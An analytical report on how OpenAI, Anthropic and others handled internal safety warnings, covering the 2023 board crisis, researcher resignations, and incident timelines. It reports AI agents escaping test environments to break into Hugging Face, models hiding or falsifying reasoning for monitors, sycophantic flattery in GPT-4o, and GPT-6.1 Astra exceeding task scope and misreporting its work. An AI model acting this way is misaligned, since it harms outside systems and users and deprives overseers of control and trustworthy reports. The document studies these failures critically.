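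The directors worried that they could not rely on Altman to tell them about a danger. The evidence above does not show that any director thought a particular model was about to cause serious harm, so the memo was mostly not a safety warning in the strict sense. But the directors' worry matters for safety even if every existing model is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of releases have a serious problem. If the chief executive reports 90% of the problems and the board hears nothing about a release, the chance that it has a serious problem is about 0.5%. If the chief executive reports only 30% of them, that chance is about 3.6%, or about seven times as high. McCauley seems to have reasoned roughly this way, since she testified that the nonprofit's oversight was in doubt just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

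Some evidence also supports treating the dismissal as an ordinary power struggle. Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had set another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, against him. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Sutskever also agreed that he had at one point supported removing Toner, who had published an article praising Anthropic while sitting on OpenAI's board. People with personal grievances can still be right about someone's honesty, but their grievances are a reason to check their examples, and the directors did too little checking.

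Complaints about honesty and complaints about safety also came from different people. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%, and one of them said most of that was on old chips. The researchers believed OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point and said the commitment had never been realistic. Replacing Altman with Murati might have improved the information reaching the board without giving safety researchers any more resources.

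### A board against its staff and investors

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it within days of deciding to. But they could not make staff work for his replacement, and an AI company is worth very little without its researchers. Microsoft's offer made the problem worse by giving staff somewhere to go together. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, so it had strong reason to keep the team intact, whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Investors were meanwhile exploring legal action to make the directors reverse their decision.

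The directors could have kept Altman out only by accepting a serious chance of losing the company. Toner apparently thought this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, and she would have been right if the alternative were a disaster. But the directors needed strong evidence of danger to justify that risk, and they mainly had evidence that Altman misled people. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work there, with Altman in charge and no nonprofit board above him. So even directors who cared only about safety had a respectable reason to give in.

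The events of November 2023 don't prove that a board can never remove a popular founder. This board gave employees no examples, warned neither staff nor investors, and lost its interim chief executive to the other side. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. A board with checked evidence, a successor willing to stay, and a promise that the share sale would go ahead might have kept many more people, though this case can't show whether that would have been enough.

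Staff can also use the threat of quitting against a leader. In OpenAI's early years, its executives discussed a plan to have rival governments, possibly including Russia's, compete to fund the company. According to The New Yorker, they dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan, but Page Hedley, who objected at the time, thought the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war. Those employees knew enough about the plan to judge it for themselves, whereas in November 2023 staff knew only that the board no longer trusted Altman.

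OpenAI's safety committee has since gained the power to halt a release. This may be easier to do than dismissing the chief executive, as the directors tried to do in 2023, because employees would keep their leader and probably most of the value of their shares. The committee still depends on the chief executive and his staff to tell it what they know.

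## Resignations, dismissals and anonymous accounts from AI companies

Outsiders, like OpenAI's board in 2023, depend on employees to tell them what managers leave out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly with very advanced AI. He refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and Altman said he had not known about them.

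Because of such terms, the small number of public complaints before May 2024 is weak evidence that staff were content. If 30 of every 100 people leaving had serious concerns and the terms silenced 27 of them, the public would have heard from only three.

Jan Leike, whose team had not received the computing power OpenAI promised it, resigned that month. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that at least eight more researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. They did not necessarily leave in protest. Schulman, who joined Anthropic to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

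### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

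In an interview the next day for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His account is therefore an insider's prediction and doesn't describe Anthropic discounting a warning, though he had worked there for only four months and had little time to see that happen.

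He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes a financial motive unlikely. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies. Neither company replied immediately to the Associated Press, whose story Fortune republished. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He stayed at the company. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

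A senior insider stated the risk more bluntly than most outside critics would, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's staff can't talk about danger. Groupthink and devotion to a leader should both make insiders play down the risk. However, a general warning disrupts a company much less than a specific one, because it doesn't require anyone to cancel a release. Someone who sincerely believes in a 10% risk over a decade can still be too lenient about a particular test result.

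### Devotion to a mission

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the most neglected risks to humanity. Such people may be devoted to the company's mission but not to Amodei.

Staff can use a company's mission to judge its leader. Anthropic's founders did so when they left OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, may have done the same when he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no example and did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

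But believing that one's own company is the responsible one can also weaken a warning, even when nobody doubts the warning itself. Suppose that only the first company to build some very powerful system matters. If Anthropic carries on, it gets there first, and the probability of disaster is p. If it stops, a rival gets there instead with probability s, and the rival's system is k times as dangerous. Stopping reduces the risk only if

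s × k × p < p, or simply s × k < 1

The danger p cancels out of the comparison. If staff think a rival would be twice as dangerous and 60% likely to take over, s × k is 1.2, which is more than 1, so stopping looks worse whether p is 0.1% or 10%. A warning that raises p equally for every company's systems doesn't change the comparison, even if staff believe it completely.

This reasoning is correct if the numbers are, so it isn't necessarily discounting. But staff have an obvious temptation to overestimate k. If rivals are only 1.5 times as dangerous, s × k is 0.9 and stopping is safer. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

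Some warnings should also change k. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. An Anthropic employee could take this as a sign that AI in general is dangerous, but it was also evidence that Anthropic might not be much more careful than OpenAI. An employee who drew only the first conclusion would be discounting the warning in the strict sense, though it is unknown whether many did.

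Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown addresses s, the chance that a rival takes over. If the other companies slowed down too, a pause would make sense even to people who think Anthropic is by far the most careful. Calling for a slowdown is easier than pausing alone, but it suggests that he isn't treating the race as a permanent excuse for not slowing down.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. New employees who care less about the mission may be less likely to make the mistake above, but they may also be less likely to raise a warning. Anthropic could have both too much faith in its mission and too little, though probably in different teams.

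Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The quotation includes no number or example. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he benefits if people want outside standards. Amodei promised after Anthropic's stock-market listing that he would not give in to business or political pressure, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

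### David Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that new rules and laws would not be enough, because the company's "culture is broken".

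He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable. Learning from mistakes might not keep up with that growth. In a hypothetical case where each generation of models fails half as often as the last but each failure does three times as much harm, total harm grows by half every generation. After four generations it is about five times as large, even though engineers have fixed most of the faults they found. An irreversible failure would also leave no next generation to improve.

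Robinson pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, and to a later failure. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatic Chinese paraphrase of the essay, describes a monitoring alarm that went off during a training run after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. This seems to be the closest Robinson comes to describing a specific safety warning. If the details are right, the response was slow, but nothing in the description suggests that a leader heard the alarm and overruled it.

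He wrote that his colleagues "try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*) and did not accuse them of bad faith. The engineer Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year and without a grievance, had also written that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. In his view, safety got more attention than outsiders assumed, though the focus was more on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm than on AI seeking power.

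When a critic and a satisfied former employee agree about people's intentions, they are probably right. But good intentions are compatible with Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". This resembles the production pressure Vaughan described at NASA.

His proposed remedy is less convincing. Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards and slow planning, and said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety. Hiring such people seems sensible, but NASA and Boeing employed many of them, and their expertise didn't help when managers failed to act on it or never heard about the problem. Robinson himself thought much of the incentive for safety had to come from outside the companies.

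OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was strengthening security in its test environments, improving real-time monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. He also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had just decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports his account. In September, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and wrote at the time that AI could very soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. His appointment also supports Pusateri's account, because people who wanted to keep warnings from the board would be unlikely to choose him.

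### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The week Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with outside evaluators.

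Balesni and Korbak both said they were told that the problem was how they had communicated with outside safety organisations. Korbak's job had included talking to two of them, METR and Redwood Research, as their technical contact when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

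Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. That would explain why she still had access, but it doesn't establish whether she used it after she no longer needed it for work.

Both sides may be partly right. A company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome, and employees who raise safety concerns can mishandle information. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule, and whether managers recorded the violations before or after the three became inconvenient, to tell which happened, but that evidence isn't public.

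Some evidence weighs against a simple story of retaliation. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine its internal records, which a company trying to hide the incident would be unlikely to do. It said it agreed with the three employees' recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, and an unnamed research leader wrote to staff that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A company would send that message whether or not it was honest.

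Even if the dismissals were fair, they could discourage warnings. An employee who has $1 million in unvested shares and sees a 5% chance of being dismissed for raising a concern faces an expected loss of $50,000. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid being dismissed too, so some will keep quiet. Publishing more of the evidence might reassure them, but it could also expose private information about the people dismissed.

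### Anonymous employees

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the broadest recent account. Published on 24 November 2026, it draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

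Employees with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These are beliefs about what executives will do or how they think, and the article does not identify a warning that an executive had already rejected. A summary in The New Voice of Ukraine two days later was less cautious, stating that staff accuse management of putting the technology race above safety.

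The number of sources is also weak evidence of how common the fear is. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so even if only one in a hundred held this view, that would be about 50 people. The open letter of July 2026, in which more than a thousand staff members at leading AI companies called for a slowdown, is better evidence of widespread concern. But people could sign it without believing that their own leaders ignore warnings, and both Amodei and Altman have since supported slowing down in some form.

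An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The article partly supports these replies, since it describes powerful models that the companies have not released.

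A company could give up a great deal of revenue by withholding a model and still run a serious risk by using it internally. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models caused the Hugging Face incident.

### Who speaks, and about what

People who resign in protest are a biased sample of employees. They probably worry more than the colleagues who stay, and journalists have less reason to write about someone who, like French-Owen, leaves contentedly. Public accounts can also understate problems, because employees who stay have shares to protect and confidentiality agreements can prevent even former staff from describing a particular test result.

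Someone who gives up money to speak is more likely to be sincere, and Kokotajlo and Coxon both did so. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. Sincere people can still be wrong, as Stockton Rush was about the *Titan*'s hull when he risked his life on it.

Very few of these accounts describe a leader overruling a warning. Leike's complaint comes close, since a senior executive told him to stop asking for the promised computing power, but it concerned resources for research. Robinson's alarm was a warning, but the account identifies no leader who rejected it. None describes an executive who was told that a particular model could cause serious harm and released it anyway.

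The more often such decisions happen, the less likely it is that all of them would stay secret. Suppose that ten people witness each decision, and that each witness has a 2% chance of describing it publicly, independently of the others. A single decision would stay secret about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but ten decisions would all stay secret only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). So the lack of examples is some evidence that leaders don't routinely overrule clear warnings, but almost no evidence that they have never done so. The evidence would be weaker if the same few people attended every meeting, or if confidentiality terms kept all the witnesses from speaking.

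Testimony also reveals pressure more readily than loyalty. Employees notice when they are overworked or afraid, whereas someone who trusted a leader's reassurance would probably remember only a problem that turned out to be minor. The people quoted here blame competition, haste, profit and fear of dismissal, and none is quoted as saying that colleagues ignored a danger out of devotion to Altman or Amodei.

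## Warnings at AI companies and the decisions that followed

Employees rarely describe specific warnings in public, but companies sometimes do, usually after something has gone wrong. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, which has also published the most detail. Its accounts include dates and decisions, but OpenAI chose what to disclose about its own decisions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and some were more concerned about tone and style. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no pre-launch test measured it. Results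 from the existing tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it.

OpenAI decided to launch because of those users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

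The users' approval was poor evidence against sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with. Suppose users prefer 80% of harmless updates to the old version, and 90% of sycophantic updates. A favourable trial would then multiply the odds that an update is sycophantic by 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1, so it should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial rewarded much the same thing as the training.

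The testers' unease deserved more weight, but how much more depends on how often they felt uneasy about sound updates. If they react this way to 60% of seriously faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, their reaction triples the odds of a fault. Starting from a 5% chance of a fault, their reaction and the user trial together raise it to about 15%, which would justify a delay if releasing a faulty update did about seven times as much harm as delaying. If testers complain about nearly every update, their complaints are almost no evidence of a fault. OpenAI doesn't say which of these cases is closer to the truth, how many testers objected, or who made the decision.

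The closest earlier case is the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when Roger Boisjoly was worried about the cold but could not quantify the danger. OpenAI's managers also had to weigh numbers against an expert's impression. There is no sign that anyone deferred to a leader, and the company mentions no deadline or competitor. Commercial considerations may still have affected the decision by shaping what the company measured, since a company that tracks whether users like a product will have much better data on that than on whether it harms them.

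OpenAI also describes the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. A third option was to spend a week testing for whatever bothered the testers, which would probably have taken little effort.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The incident is the best-documented failure to act on a warning at an AI company. Staff had at least three opportunities to stop it. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

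| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
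| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents' role in the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

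The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The decision to resume testing fits structural secrecy, because information held within the company did not reach the people who most needed it. A team had seen both the messages and the internet access in May, and the on-call responders had found the message board on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was.

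This is also a hidden profile, in which nobody has enough of the evidence to be alarmed. In the earlier stopping-rule example, staff put the chance of serious harm at 0.2% and should stop if it exceeds 1%. If each of the three discoveries independently tripled the odds, a team that knew about only one would estimate about 0.6% and continue, while someone who knew about all three would estimate about 5% and stop. The July discovery probably more than tripled the odds, since agents had already taken over an internal service. That makes resuming within two days harder to justify.

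The advice on 27 June looks more like misjudgement. The responders had traced the alert to its source, so they had the main facts. They may have reasoned that a test of hacking skills is bound to set off security alarms. That would be sensible for an ordinary alarm, but these agents were coordinating through an improvised message board, which the test did not require.

Staff noticed an anomaly, reviewed it and let the work continue, which makes the evidence for normalization stronger than the incident alone would suggest. But Vaughan's theory also requires the accepted anomaly to become a precedent. OpenAI's accounts contain no report of anyone in June citing what had happened in May, or of anyone in July citing what had happened in June. If the leaders in July didn't know about the message board, they could hardly have treated it as normal. The sequence also took about six weeks, whereas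 NASA accepted O-ring damage over several years.

Commercial pressure is a weak explanation for letting one test run on, because stopping it would have required little sacrifice. People may refuse even an easy precaution if they think nothing is wrong, as with the photographs of *Columbia*'s wing. Pressure could have had an indirect effect, for example by leaving staff too busy to compare what they had noticed, which would fit David Robinson's complaint about constant sprinting.

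OpenAI says that monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert, and staff had let the test continue after an alert two weeks earlier. A more relevant change is that responders must now pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Robinson described a slow response to a later alarm, which suggests that such a pause was still not automatic.

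OpenAI doesn't say whether the team in May told anyone, why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who approved the restart. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period begins after all three missed opportunities, so the outside investigators could not fill these gaps. OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how much it was at fault. A critic in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* noticed that the shorter one says early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

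More evidence may emerge. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Internal messages from 27 June would be especially useful because they could show whether staff thought the behaviour was harmless, or dangerous but inconvenient to stop.

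### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a specified dangerous ability. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Her article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such policies.

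Since the change, Anthropic can choose whether to pause after a test result that would once have required it to. No known test result prompted the change, so it isn't an example of a discounted warning.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason, saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a dangerous ability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

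Karnofsky's argument has merit, because a strict rule is useless if it makes people unwilling to report what would trigger it. Suppose that under the strict rule staff acknowledge 40% of dangerous abilities, and the company pauses every time. Under the looser rule they acknowledge 90%, but the company pauses for only some of them. The looser rule leads to as many pauses only if the company pauses for at least about 44% of the abilities staff acknowledge (0.40 / 0.90). If it pauses for 30% of them, it pauses for only 27% of all dangerous abilities, though outsiders may learn about more of them.

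However, his assurance about Anthropic's past judgements weakens the case for the change. If staff were resisting the pressure, the old rule was still working and the gain in honesty was only hypothetical. He could reply that the pressure would grow as models came closer to the thresholds, which seems likely.

Critics say the change was predictable. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models would not tolerate rules that reduce their returns. Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law shortly before the law took effect. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On her account, Anthropic is legally bound only by this vaguer document, and its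 detailed promises are voluntary.

The prediction was good, but it doesn't show that the change made Anthropic's decisions worse. To show that, critics would need to identify a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one allowed, and none is publicly known. It would also help to know what Anthropic's staff said about the change beforehand, and whether they had a particular upcoming model in mind.

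Anthropic acted openly and gave reasons, as it did with the policy's clause about rivals, so this looks like a conscious choice rather than normalization. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, Kaplan's explanation counts as evidence that competition loosened the rules, and Karnofsky's that the company had learned something about how its rules worked.

### Two models called Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The warning delayed GPT-6 Astra, which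 OpenAI released in September.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. It was worse at staying within the limits of its assigned task and at reporting truthfully what it had done. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, which would have been an obvious occasion to announce a new model.

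This is the clearest public example of a company heeding a safety warning despite commercial momentum. The warning was easier to act on than the one in the GPT-4o case because the evidence was a measured decline from an earlier model, and the person describing it ran the safety work. The faults also resembled the behaviour that had embarrassed OpenAI in July, so people had already seen the trouble they could cause.

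The cancellation probably also cost OpenAI less than it seems to have. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could go on selling it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had advertised that model as better at "staying within its authorized scope", so a successor that was worse at this would have been awkward to sell. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, even if they never think about catastrophes. A company that cared only about revenue might therefore have made the same decision, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a safe choice meant falling behind a rival for a year.

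The public account comes largely from a senior employee whose company had reason to publicize it. It doesn't give the test scores or the level that would have been acceptable, and it leaves out whether anyone argued for releasing the model. Gangwar (2026) also points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI could still release the model later.

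### The calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him.

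Amodei's position had apparently changed within a month. In mid-August Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Amodei thought the danger came mainly from other companies, or that no company should slow down alone.

There is no clear public example of a company changing a decision because of his call. OpenAI's August pauses came before it. After Altman's endorsement, OpenAI said in late September that it would temporarily halt training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, and it then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But the training halt came after a series of incidents with agents, and OpenAI cancelled the model because of its test results. The training delay that Anthropic described to Mills was meant to improve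 security.

OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within about two weeks of Altman's endorsement. The releases make his endorsement weak evidence of what OpenAI will do, though Altman isn't necessarily being hypocritical, since he may see no point in slowing down alone. Better evidence would be a company postponing a model that had passed its tests, or signing an agreement with dates that its rivals could check.

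### Disputed thresholds at xAI, Google and OpenAI

Dated internal warnings from xAI, Google and Meta are very hard to find. The nearest equivalents are test results and public questions about whether a company followed its own rules. Gallagher's article describes several of these.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher replies that a loss of control is arguably more likely with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

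This is the nearest thing to a documented case of a company releasing a model above its own published limit. If the exception was not in the rules beforehand, xAI changed the standard after seeing the result. The threshold did not stop the release, but the reason is unclear because it is not known whether anyone inside the company objected. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance could move such a score by about three percentage points in either direction, so the result gives little assurance that the model's true rate was below 50%.

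Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. Google may well have done the testing it promised, but the complaint is that it published no results at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether there had been a warning.

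OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" threshold for hacking. Critics said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. But it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

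In February, OpenAI treated the lack of evidence for a dangerous ability as a reason not to apply a safeguard, but in August it slowed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out such an ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the agents in the July incident had worked independently for days. Those agents ran on models later than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't prove that the critics were right about that model, but it may help explain why OpenAI became more cautious.

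### Why OpenAI dominates the record

The number of known cases at each company depends on how much that company reveals. OpenAI has the most cases here of both ignoring warnings and acting on them, but other companies may have more that are not public. If one company overruled 10 warnings and half became public, while another overruled 30 and 5% became public, outsiders would know of five cases at the first and one or two at the second.

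Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Neither is known to have published a comparable list of who noticed what and when, so it is unclear whether their staff responded well or missed as many signs as OpenAI's did.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Users noticed the problem with GPT-4o themselves, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A company has much less reason to explain an overruled warning about an internal model if nobody outside was harmed. The European Union requires companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage in July was never put on the market. Companies do have a reason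 to publicize a warning that led them to cancel a release, because the cancellation makes them look responsible.

Comparing decisions within one company avoids some of this distortion. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later was more cautious, but the warning was also much clearer, so the decision did not test that promise. A better test would be a model that users love and that passes every formal evaluation, but that a few experienced testers still don't trust.

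## Surveys and outside ratings of AI companies

The public cases depend on what companies reveal and on what goes visibly wrong. Companies in other industries also use safety-climate questionnaires to ask staff how their employer treats safety. No frontier AI company appears to have published the results of one. Outsiders rely on ratings of company policies, surveys of people who volunteer to respond, and a few independent reviews of a company's evidence.

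### Measuring safety climate

The Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire, which Pete Kines and colleagues published in 2011, is a typical example. Employees rate their agreement with 50 statements on a four-point scale. Some statements are about managers, such as whether they encourage people to follow safety rules when the schedule is tight, or whether fear of punishment discourages people from reporting near misses. Others are about colleagues and the safety system.

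Researchers reverse the scores for negative statements, average each person's answers, and then average across the group. They also check that members of the group agree, because safety climate is a shared perception. A common measure is

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance expected from random answers)

On a question with four possible answers, random answering has a variance of 1.25. If half a team answers 2 and half answers 3, the average is 2.5, the variance is 0.25 and agreement is 0.8, above the usual cut-off of 0.7. If half answer 1 and half answer 4, the average is still 2.5, but the variance is 2.25 and agreement is −0.8, so the team has no shared climate.

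Averages could be especially misleading at a large AI company. If 100 evaluators rate its handling of safety at 1.5 on average and the 4,900 other employees rate it at 3.5, the company's average is 3.46. That average looks healthy, although the evaluators, who produce many of the warnings, think the company handles safety badly.

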